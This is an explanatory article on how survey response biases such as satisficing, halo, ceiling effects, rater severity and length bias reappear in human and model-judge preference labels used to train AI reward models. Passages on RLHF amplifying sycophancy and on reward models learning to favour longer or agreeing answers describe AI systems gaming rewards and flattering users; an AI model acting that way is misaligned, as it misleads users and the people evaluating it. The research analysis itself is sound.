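# Survey response biases and their counterparts in AI preference data

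## How survey ratings and preference labels are made

Response bias is a systematic gap between the answers people give in a survey and what they think or have done. Researchers have documented many such biases. Respondents agree too readily, let one good impression influence every rating, or react to the order of the options, and many people never answer at all. Developers of AI language models now collect similar judgments in very large numbers. A person reads two of a model's responses to the same request and marks the better one, or scores a single response. The recorded judgment is a preference label, and the person who gives it, paid or volunteer, is an annotator.

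Developers use these labels to rank models and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to the labels, which gives any response a single score, and then train a second model to write responses that score highly. Distortions in the labels can therefore carry over into the finished system's behaviour.

### Answering a survey question

Psychologists divide the task of answering a survey question, such as when a hotel guest rates the cleanliness of a room from 1 to 5, into four steps. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) describes these steps for AI researchers who collect training data. The guest works out what the question and the options mean (comprehension), searches memory for relevant facts, such as a dusty shelf or fresh towels (retrieval), combines those facts into a judgment (integration), and fits the judgment to one of the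 numbers (mapping). People sometimes return to an earlier step, because looking at the options can change how they read the question or remind them of something.

Errors can occur at every step. The guest may take "cleanliness" to include the worn carpet, which the hotel did not intend, or may have forgotten the first night of the stay. The guest may not make the effort to weigh a spotless bathroom against a dusty floor. At the last step, the respondent may find that no option fits, or may change a true answer that feels too private, as people do when a survey asks about drinking. Answers about opinions are more prone to error than answers about facts, because people often have no settled opinion to retrieve and instead form one when asked, based on whatever the wording and the earlier questions have brought to mind.

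Doing all four steps properly is tiring, and many respondents don't. *Satisficing* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) used data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a large American survey, to examine the hypothesis that people settle for a satisfactory answer when the best one would take too much effort. Jon Krosnick developed the idea in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). Some respondents retrieve or integrate information carelessly, and others skip both steps and just pick an answer. Both count as satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with less thought than the question needs.

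Survey respondents sometimes satisfice, meaning they take shortcuts when answering. Eckman and colleagues report that eye-tracking studies show respondents leaving some options unread when a question asks them to tick all that apply. Shortcuts become more common as a survey gets longer, and respondents tend to ignore instructions and definitions. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) treats satisficing as a useful supplement to the four steps of answering a question because it adds motivation, which the purely cognitive account neglects.

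### How labelling resembles a survey, and how it differs

An annotator's screen looks much like a web survey, with something to read and a closed set of answers, so the four steps apply with little change. For example, an annotator may be asked to choose the more helpful of two responses. In *Position*, which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. This is a failure of comprehension, but it can look like a difference in taste. The other three steps can also fail, as when an annotator lacks the knowledge to check a medical claim, gives up on weighing accuracy against tone, or finds no button for "both are bad".

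Eckman and colleagues also describe how labelling tasks differ from surveys. Survey respondents answer many different questions and finish when there are none left, while annotators answer nearly the same question repeatedly, often until they choose to stop, so they have more opportunity to get bored. Respondents mostly answer questions about themselves, while annotators mostly judge an object they are shown. This difference is smaller for preference labels, which are often meant to record a personal opinion about the object.

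Surveys and preference labels also serve different purposes. A pollster who asks adults whether they have health insurance wants to know the share of the population without it. A developer collects preference labels to train a model that can predict labels for responses nobody has judged yet, and has no interest in the share of annotators who preferred a particular response. An error on one item therefore does little harm, but errors that follow a pattern do much more because the model learns the pattern. Both kinds of data collection still need accurate answers from people whose judgments represent the relevant population.

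The best evidence that Eckman and colleagues offer on whether survey findings carry over to labelling is an experiment on hate speech. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators in the United States to one of five screen designs for labelling 3,000 tweets. One design offered hate speech, offensive language or neither on a single screen, and annotators could tick both of the first two. The other four asked about hate speech and offensive language separately, either on consecutive screens for each tweet or in two passes through the whole batch. Each tweet received three sets of labels under each design.

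All the designs used the same tweets and definitions. When both labels were on a single screen, annotators marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. When hate speech was on one screen and offensive language on the next, the figures were 58.8% for offensive language and 29.6% for hate speech. Across all four split designs, the figures ranged from 54.4% to 59.0% for offensive language and from 28.2% to 33.5% for hate speech.

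Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on the labels from each design, using BERT, an older and fairly small language model. The layout of the form affected the classifiers' predictions about which new tweets were offensive. The classifiers trained on split-screen labels agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, but they agreed with the single-screen classifier at only 0.68 to 0.75.

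It is less clear whether splitting the questions gives *better* labels. Eckman and colleagues present the result as an improvement, and on offensive language the single-screen classifier scored lowest on a test set pooled from all five designs (77.2% balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, against 79.2% to 80.2%). On hate speech it ranked in the middle. These scores measure agreement with other annotators' labels, since no independent truth about offensiveness was available, and Kern and colleagues conclude that no design was clearly superior. They also could not determine what caused the differences between designs. Annotators may have satisficed by ticking one box and moving on, they may have favoured the first button, or seeing both categories together may have made them think harder about the distinction.

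### From the annotator's screen to the reward model

Several more people handle a preference label than handle a survey answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an early interface from the AI company Anthropic in which the annotator talks with a model, receives two possible answers and chooses between them on an eight-point scale. The scale runs from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Before training, the developers reduce the rating to a record of which answer won, so a slight preference for an answer is recorded the same way as a strong one.

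The winner need not be correct, either. It only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

Most large AI developers buy preference labels from vendors, who recruit the annotators, agree detailed instructions with the buyer and deliver the labels in batches. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of roughly 33,000 prompts, according to Zhao's *Lecture 18* (2026). Each ranking breaks down into pairs, six for four responses and 36 for nine, so this small group supplied a great many comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an openly released dataset, required three to five independent annotators for every pair.

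The reward model is usually a language model that produces a number in place of text. The developer trains it on prompts that each have a chosen and a rejected response, adjusting it so that the chosen one scores higher. After enough pairs, it can score responses no annotator has seen. The developer then trains the main model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from its starting version.

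A model judge can take the annotator's place. The developer prompts a language model with the request and the two responses, asks which is better, and records the verdict as the label. The later steps stay the same. Model judges are attractive because they are cheaper. In AlpacaFarm, a 2023 simulation of human feedback that Zhao describes, model judgments cost about $600 where human ones would have cost about $13,000. The judges agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other about 66% of the time. These rates don't show whether the disagreements are scattered or all lean one way. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 model judges, and they warn that judges can still differ systematically from people after a correction for the order of the responses. Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference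 data behind the latest models is unknown.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and its bias terms

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two responses at

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the first response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training a reward model finds scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Leaderboards use the same formula with one score for each model instead of one for each response.

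Nothing in it restricts r to quality. *Lecture 8*, a companion to Lambert's book, lists what the single number has to absorb: helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, length, the annotator's psychology and the interface. Researchers who want to separate some of these write them in as extra terms. Three of them together give

P(first preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + b + c(L₁ − L₂) + d(A₁ − A₂)).

Here b is the advantage of being shown first, and if b is negative, the response shown second has the advantage. L is the length of a response, and c measures how strongly extra length attracts votes. A is 1 if the response agrees with the user's stated opinion and 0 otherwise, so d measures how strongly agreement attracts votes.

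*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, takes the position term from a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver, and Cai and colleagues estimate a separate b for each model judge. *RSI Arena* (2026) and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which both analyse public votes between pairs of AI answers, add terms for differences in length and formatting. The agreement indicator comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), who use it to work out when annotators' liking for agreement passes into the learned reward. Even with such terms, *What Wins a Vote?* cautions against reading the remaining score as pure skill, since it still contains every unmeasured influence.

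An ordinary reward model has none of these terms, and the effect of omitting them depends on the bias. Suppose two responses are equally good and b is 0.3. The response shown first then wins 57% of the time, but if the developer shuffles the order, each response is first half the time and the advantage cancels. If a difference in length contributes the 0.3 instead, the longer response wins 57% of the time in either position, so shuffling doesn't help. Because length is detectable in the text, the reward model learns to score the longer response 0.3 higher. The same applies to agreement with the user.

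### Random noise and systematic bias

Annotators also make plain mistakes, but these are less of a worry. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a half-committed annotator as someone who judges carefully with probability η and otherwise labels at random, which is close to the extreme form of satisficing. If careful annotators would prefer a response 80% of the time and η is 0.7, the labels favor it 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%, of the time. The noise shrinks the better response's lead in reward from about 1.4 to 0.9 but never changes which response comes out ahead.

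Reward models can still work well when many of their training labels are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced growing shares of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The score was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random and 0.757 with half. It fell close to the 0.5 expected from guessing only when every label was random, at 0.532.

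A shift that annotators share does not average out as more labels are collected. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the arithmetic for annotators under stress. If a fraction f of the labels come from people in a shifted state, and that state raises the probability of preferring a certain style by δ, the recorded probability rises by f × δ. With f at 0.20 and δ at 0.15, an even 50% becomes 53%, and the reward model gives the favoured style a reward about 0.12 higher. Collecting ten times as many labels only measures the 53% more precisely. The paper has no direct evidence that stress shifts preference labels in this way, and its numbers are illustrative, but the algebra holds for any shared bias, such as one towards length or flattery.

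*ABC-Align* (2026) makes the same contrast in a simulation. Its simulated human annotators judge by the true reward plus enough random noise to make roughly 30% of pairs ambiguous. Its biased labeller has no random noise, so it would do very well on a test of consistency. But its scoring rule deviates from the true one, and the larger the deviation, the more of its labels are wrong.

This limits what the usual quality checks can do. Using several annotators per pair, as in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, will dilute one person's mistakes. But if all of them lean towards the longer answer, they will agree with each other, and their agreement will be mistaken for quality. Satisficing can add noise, when a tired annotator clicks at random, or a bias that the reward model can learn, when an annotator always takes the response that looks more thorough.

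## Halo and ceiling effects on rating scales

People who rate several qualities of the same person give scores that are too close together. Edward Thorndike described this pattern as halo in 1920. A rater thinks of somebody as generally good or generally inferior, and every separate rating shifts towards that impression. One judge in his data scored 137 aviation cadets. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an older textbook, this judge's scores for intelligence correlated .64 with those for character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly.) Intelligence and physique may be slightly related, but they are unlikely to be related that strongly.

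*Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) reviewed more than 20 articles on the quality of ratings. Researchers largely agreed that the halo effect is a failure to tell apart qualities that could vary independently, but they disagreed on how to measure it, so two studies of "halo" could have measured different things. Some correlated the traits across all the people rated. Some ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many scores, and took a single dominant dimension as a sign of strong halo. Others checked how much one rater's scores for one person varied from trait to trait, or whether particular raters favoured particular people on all traits.

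Saal and colleagues also cite Nisbett and Wilson's (1977) distinction between weak and strong halo effects. In the weak form, the rater's overall impression fills in for missing information. In the strong form, it changes judgments of traits the rater already knows enough about. An annotator who can't check a medical claim and trusts it because the response is fluent shows the weak form. One who has checked the claim, found it doubtful and still gives the response a high accuracy score because its tone is pleasant shows the strong form. Only an experiment can demonstrate the strong form, because the researcher has to change one trait while holding the others constant.

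### True and illusory halo

Scores on different questions can correlate without bias, because good qualities often go together. A lecturer who prepares carefully is likely to be both clear and well organised, and a student who gives that lecturer high scores for both is right. Michela (2022), in *Toward understanding and quantifying halo in students’ evaluation of teaching*, calls this true halo, and calls the part of the correlation that comes from the rater illusory halo. He lists a median correlation between teaching survey questions of .38 in one study, .80 in another and just under .60 at his own university, but none of these figures shows how much of the correlation is illusory.

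Researchers can get around the problem by asking about something that cannot be true. Serra and McNeely (2020), whose study Michela describes, asked students how likely it was that their instructor kept a pet tiger or had tears with magical healing powers. Their answers correlated .23 with their overall rating of the instructor. Teaching skill cannot explain this correlation, although a habit of giving high numbers to every question might explain some of it.

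Michela was replying to Cannon and Cipriani (2022), who had concluded that universities need not worry about halo. In their data, students' ratings of whether the lecture room was adequate tracked the number of seats per student, so the ratings still reflected real conditions despite halo. They also reasoned that halo makes one teacher's ratings on different qualities more alike but can widen the differences between teachers, which does no harm if the aim is to tell good teachers from bad ones. Michela objects that seats are about as concrete as survey topics get, and that earlier reviews found the least halo on concrete questions. A question like "Were the explanations clear?" leaves far more room for a general impression to influence the rating.

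Second, he objects that the widening helps only if the general impression is accurate. In one experiment he cites, students in active-learning classes learned more than students in traditional lectures but gave lower ratings. In five of six studies of course sequences, such as Calculus I followed by Calculus II, students from the higher-rated first courses got lower marks in the second. The same condition applies to preference labels. Halo removes only detail if an annotator's overall impression of a response is sound, but if that impression comes from polish, halo also distorts the scores for accuracy and helpfulness.

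In *Investigating Halo and Ceiling Effects in Student Evaluations of Instruction*, Keeley, English and colleagues (2013) experimentally varied specific teaching behaviours in a videotaped lecture between good and bad, and had 537 students at three universities rate the lecture. The halo effect persisted even though the rating form had features meant to prevent it. They concluded that raters seem to need direct instruction in how to use the form.

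### Crowding at the top of the scale

Keeley and colleagues also tested a remedy for the ceiling effect, in which ratings cluster so near the top of a scale that good and very good look the same. They lengthened the usual five-point scale to seven or nine points, but this didn't help.

Suppose three annotators score responses on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the ceiling. For any response, one annotator judges its quality a point too low, one judges it correctly and one judges it a point too high. Each rounds their judgment to the nearest whole number, and none can give a score above 5.

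| Response | Real quality | Impressions | Recorded scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.6 | 1.6, 2.6, 3.6 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 |
| B | 3.8 | 2.8, 3.8, 4.8 | 3, 4, 5 | 4.00 |
| C | 4.6 | 3.6, 4.6, 5.6 | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 |
| D | 5.8 | 4.8, 5.8, 6.8 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 |
| E | 7.0 | 6.0, 7.0, 8.0 | 5, 5, 5 | 5.00 |

B is better than A, D is better than C, and E is better than D, each by 1.2, but the recorded gaps are 1.00, 0.33 and zero. Adding annotators of the same kind would not recover the difference between D and E, because every annotator has already given both the highest score available.

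Online marketplaces show how a ceiling can form over time. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had grown substantially more positive in five marketplaces. Sellers may have improved, of course. In an earlier version of the work, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), which covers a single marketplace, they attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to raters applying lower standards, and some of the rest to raters who really were more satisfied. (A press summary, INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?*, quotes Filippas as saying flatly that greater satisfaction is not the cause.)

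One explanation for inflated ratings is that buyers want to avoid harming sellers. How much a score harms a seller depends on what future customers infer from it, which depends on the scores other sellers get. Once most sellers have five stars, a four-star rating does harm, so buyers who want to avoid this give five, and the average rises again. Evidence from one marketplace supports this explanation. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate when the marketplace suddenly made it public.

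An annotator who gives a chatbot's answer a 2 harms nobody and has no reaction to fear, so this cause of ceiling effects has no obvious counterpart in preference labelling, though scores can still cluster for other reasons. Saal and colleagues use "range restriction" for ratings that cluster at any point of a scale, and HelpSteer2, a public dataset of human scores for AI assistants' replies, shows a good deal of it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that a rule that gives a fixed score regardless of the reply exactly matches 60.0% of the human labels in their sample. Inexpensive 2026 models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which were given the replies, matched between 39% and 55%.

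That comparison is weak evidence of who judges better. When most labels have the same value, a rater who tries to tell items apart will often match fewer labels than one who gives every item that value. Bunched scores also weaken correlations. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model judge and 16 human experts scored responses from 1 to 5. Where both gave nearly everything a score close to 5, too little variation remained to test whether they ranked the responses alike.

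### Severity in twelve model judges

Raters also differ in how harshly they score. By 1931, psychologists were calling raters who score well above the midpoint "lenient" and those who stay near the bottom "severe." The most common measure of this in the articles that Saal and colleagues reviewed was the distance between the average rating and the midpoint. That measure assumes that the average employee deserves a midpoint score, which good hiring and training should make false. A better test is to have several raters score the same items. Human raters seldom have time to do this at scale, but it is practical with language models.

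In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 model judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 2,377 student essays at least three times each, for about $460. Of the essays, 977 were practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, with a total score from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English-language essays from a public collection called ASAP, each already scored by two trained people. A finding about severity in essay scores need not hold for preference labels, but the design is unusually complete, and Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses before collecting the data.

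On the Brazilian essays, the most lenient judge, Meta's Llama 3.3, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below. That is a spread of 219 points for the same essays under the same rubric. Every judge other than Llama 3.3 was harsher than the human raters. The human scores come from online correction platforms that do not identify their raters, which makes the comparison with humans somewhat less certain but does not affect the spread between judges.

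On ASAP, the two trained raters of each essay set differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the eleven model judges differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will naturally spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was still 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'.

Developers commonly choose a model judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores, a check that would have missed these differences in severity. Subtracting 150 points from every score, for example, leaves the correlation unchanged. Here all 12 correlations fell between .47 and .56, and Llama 3.3 (.50) and Sonnet 4.6 (.53) look about equally good by that measure. With a pass mark of 600, though, a judge's severity can determine whether an essay passes. Amazon's Nova Lite averaged 148 points below the human scores, and essays that passed on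 the human scores but failed on Nova Lite's made up 56% of the whole sample.

Severity also changed when a provider replaced a model with its successor.

| Change of judge | Average shift on the 1,000-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

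A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would see its pupils' average fall by 133 points even though nobody's writing had got worse. Other version changes shift scores up or down, even within one company's models. Sunkavalli reached every model through one hosting service, so a change in the service's software could account for part of a shift. The hypothesis that score shifts would pass unnoticed because agreement with human scores would stay flat was wrong, since agreement also changed in four of the five cases. Sonnet 4's provider also withdrew access to the model halfway through the study.

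Nine of the 12 judges were consistent enough with a single scoring, and the other three with two, but averaging repeated scores from a harsh judge does not remove the harshness.

Rao and Callison-Burch found severity in data closer to preference labels. They used seven datasets, including chatbot replies from HelpSteer2, answers to everyday questions, dialogues and learners' essays. On six of the seven, all three language models gave lower scores on average than the human raters did. The gap was widest on the learners' essays, where people put 36.3% of the labels in the top two levels and no language model put more than 4.2% there. Rounding exaggerates that gap, because nearly half of the human essay labels were averages halfway between two levels, which the study rounded up. Perplexity's Decider, a classifier built for this kind of grading, was an exception on HelpSteer2, where it matched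 63.1% of the labels and its errors tended to be generous. Its training data included HelpSteer2's scores, so it may just have learned how those annotators tend to score.

Many model judges accept wrong outputs when asked whether they are correct, so harsh scores on a quality scale don't show that the judges are strict in general. If one judge scores both responses in a pair, a constant offset in its scores doesn't affect the comparison. Severity does distort the comparison when different raters score the two responses, or when a new version of the judge replaces the old one partway through. For example, suppose human raters would give two essays 600 each. Llama 3.3 would on average give the first 630 and Sonnet 4.6 would give the second 411, and a reward model trained on those scores would be trained to predict a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

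Judges' severity can also vary with essay quality, so one fixed correction per judge will not always be enough. On two of the four ASAP essay sets, judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which narrows the range of scores. This did not happen on a third set, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, a set of long narratives.

### Measuring the halo that remains

Sunkavalli's audit also measured halo in a way that tries to separate the illusory part from the true part. Each Brazilian essay has five sub-scores, called competencies, each running from 0 to 200 in steps of 40. The first step is to fit a statistical model, the many-facet Rasch model, that predicts every sub-score:

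log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives score level k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gives the level just below. Higher essay quality (θ) makes the higher level more likely, while a more severe judge (α) or a more difficult competency (δ) makes it less likely. The term ρ accounts for differences between repeated scorings, and τₖ accounts for some steps on the scale being harder to reach than others.

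The second step is to subtract the model's predicted score from the judge's score. Suppose that, allowing for the judge's severity, the model predicts 120 for an essay on both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 on both. Both residuals are +40. On another essay with the same predictions, the judge gives 80 on both, so both residuals are −40. If this pattern continues over hundreds of essays, the residuals for grammar and argument are highly correlated. If the judge is as likely to deviate in opposite directions on the two as in the same direction, the correlation is near zero. Residual halo is the average of these correlations over all ten pairs of the five competencies, after dividing each residual by its expected spread.

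The subtraction makes a large difference. The judges' mean residual halo was .264, with individual judges between .15 and .49. Their raw sub-scores correlated between .48 and .79, which on its own might suggest that they could hardly tell one competency from another.

Even the residual figure is not purely halo. The formula gives each essay one overall quality, so if careful writers tend to be good at both spelling and grammar but not at argument, the residuals for spelling and grammar will move together even without halo. It therefore makes sense to compare the model judges with trained human raters, using the same calculation for both. The audit produced two answers. In the comparison planned in advance, the human benchmark came from two ASAP essay sets on which trained raters had given trait scores. Raters of one set showed almost no residual halo (.00 to .07), and raters of the other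 showed .26. The model judges showed more than the pooled human figure of .148, by just enough to count as worse under the margin Sunkavalli had set beforehand.

But the judges had scored Portuguese essays on five competencies, while the human raters had scored English essays on different traits. So Sunkavalli had 11 of the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the difference in halo between judges and humans reversed.

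| Essay set | Model judges, range | Model judges, median | Two trained human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| ASAP set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

No model judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set, so the audit provides no credible evidence that model judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli considers the question open, partly because the extra check came only after the first result was known.

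The table may also overstate the difference between the human raters and the judges. The same humans had residual halo of .00 to .26 when the statistical model contained only humans, and .36 to .59 when it also contained the judges. A likely explanation is how the model estimates an essay's quality. With only two humans, any impression they share counts as quality and leaves no residual. Adding 11 judges moves the estimate towards the judges' consensus, so the humans' shared impression appears as halo while much of the judges' own does not. If this explanation is right, the same-instrument check favoured the judges.

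The audit's practical finding is better supported. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score 125 essays on one competency per call, so that a judge's other scores were not in its context. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. When a language model writes five scores in one reply, each score becomes part of the input for the next, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The remaining halo may come from the essay itself, since a judge that scores only grammar still reads the whole text.

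It is unclear whether scoring each criterion separately makes the scores more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language models with the whole rubric at once and with one criterion at a time, and reached the same main conclusions. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had four OpenAI models score one business venture on ten criteria from 0 to 100, together or separately. Many scores changed, usually by a few points and once by about 15, but without a correct score for comparison, we can't tell whether they became more accurate.

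Preference datasets that rate each response on several attributes have the same problem as the ratings of Thorndike's cadets. Rao and Callison-Burch report that scores for correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2 correlate at .94. A wrong answer is rarely helpful, so much of that correlation must be true halo. But with a correlation this high, the correctness scores add little information to the helpfulness scores, and a developer who wants to train on the two separately has very little data that distinguishes them.

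### Impressions formed outside the response

A first impression can also come from something other than the work being rated. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, recruited 162 people to each use one of six language models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each person first saw a page introducing the model. A third saw an accurate page, a third saw the page of a stronger model, and the rest saw the page of a weaker one. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5. Everyone then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating a picture, writing a message for a job application, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

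Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, against 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. After the three tasks, both groups had more realistic views, but a gap remained. The quality of what people produced with the model depended on the actual model, not on its description.

People's ratings changed most where the model had exceeded or fallen short of their expectations, and task performance did not predict the change. But each person reported both whether the model met expectations and how good it seemed afterwards in the same session, so the association could itself be a halo effect, with a general good or bad feeling about the experience influencing both answers.

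Morabito and colleagues conclude that preference data, including the votes behind public leaderboards, may measure expectations at least as much as the models themselves. This is a reasonable concern for ratings of a named product, but extending it to leaderboards goes beyond what the experiment tested, since participants rated one model whose name they had been told. Annotators who compare two unlabelled responses have no product name to remind them of a sales pitch, and neither do voters on sites that hide the models' names until after the vote. The result applies more directly to the thumbs-up and star ratings that companies collect inside their own branded products.

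Model judges also react to reputations. Camuffo and colleagues asked a language model, in the role of an investor, which of two business plans was more likely to succeed, and told it that a named person backed the plan. The name was Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi, a study author presumably unknown to the model. Either famous name moved the model's choice by about 13 percentage points compared with Kazemi's, and their effects differed by less than one point.

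The study calls this a halo effect, and it has the form of one, because fame in one field changes the score in another. But a rich and well-connected backer does make a start-up more likely to succeed, so some of the 13 points could be a reasonable inference. Each name also had only 20 repeated answers about a single pair of plans. Asking which plan was better *written* would have been a cleaner test. The experiment shows that model judges respond to a prestige cue, but not how much of that response is bias.

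### Ratings or comparisons

Several of these problems disappear if annotators compare two responses instead of scoring them. Responses D and E in the earlier example both averaged 5.00, but an annotator who sees them side by side can still say that E is better. In HelpSteer2-Preference, which added comparisons to HelpSteer2, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. Comparison also removes the effect of severity, since a harsh annotator is harsh on both responses.

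Developers have often assumed that comparing responses is also easier and more reliable than rating them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students, who judged 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. Each student scored the responses individually from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between them. Two students judging the same pair agreed on the winner, or on a tie, 59% of the time when they compared the responses directly and 54% when the result was inferred from their separate scores. Corrected for chance, agreement was almost the same for the two methods, at .40 and .38.

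More surprisingly, the winner implied by a student's own scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may capture different things, or different aspects of one thing. The main advantage of comparison is that it avoids ceiling effects, but this test could show little of that advantage because the single scores were spread fairly evenly over the five points.

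The drawback of comparisons is that they do not record absolute quality. Choosing between two excellent summaries produces the same record as choosing between two useless ones, with one winner and one loser. Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, no number of comparisons can determine how high the scores for a given request should be. A reward model may give the best answer to one question a 3 and a poor answer to another question a 4, and still be consistent with the labels. Anyone who wants to know whether a response is good enough to show to a user also needs some ratings or another fixed standard.

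Pairwise comparison does not remove halo effects, because the general impression comes from the response, not from how the annotator uses a scale. If a confident tone makes one of two equally accurate responses seem more accurate, annotators will choose it more often. Extra length can have the same effect. A single choice also makes halo harder to detect. When annotators give each response five sub-scores, a researcher can compute the residual correlations between them and see signs of a problem. A record of only which response won contains no separate trait scores to correlate.

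## Length and formatting as signs of quality

An annotator can see at a glance that one response is twice as long as another, but checking whether it is also more accurate takes work. Length bias means favouring a longer response beyond what its content merits. It may be a form of halo effect, in which a noticeable trait, length, shifts judgments of qualities the annotator has not checked. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a paper on training reward models, suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with better or more complete ones, but does not test this.

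The rival explanation is that longer answers often contain more information. If someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, an answer with three methods and a warning about bleach is more useful than "try salt", and preferring it is not a bias. This would be true halo, as with the lecturer who is both clear and well organised. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a way to remove the influence of length but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Users sometimes explicitly ask for long, detailed answers.

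### Padding or information

Separating the two explanations requires responses that differ in length but not in content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare altered versions of its own answers with the originals. Versions that pasted the same answer three times were three times as long but added no information, and they won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. The originals lost to answers prompted to be more thorough and beat answers prompted to be concise. The researchers conclude that length matters mainly through the amount of information it adds.

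The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. An answer that repeats itself three times looks broken to any reader, so it is a poor test of ordinary padding. The study's measure of information also rises with word count, so comparing concise and thorough answers cannot show whether the judge rewarded information or length.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used subtler padding. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expansion of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer at −0.12. (In one place Soumik writes that all five preferred the shorter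 answers, which these figures contradict.)

Another 25 pairs each contained a complete answer and a copy of it cut off partway. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So the judges can recognise when a longer answer is more complete, and three of the five also reward padding.

### Early findings on length in RLHF

Researchers noticed the problem when models trained with RLHF began to write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, then used each reward model's scores to train a language model.

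| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 55.7% | .72 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | .55 | 53% |
| RLCD | A model told to write better and worse answers | 63.1% | .67 | 27% |

The last column compares answers of similar length before and after RLHF. On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers.

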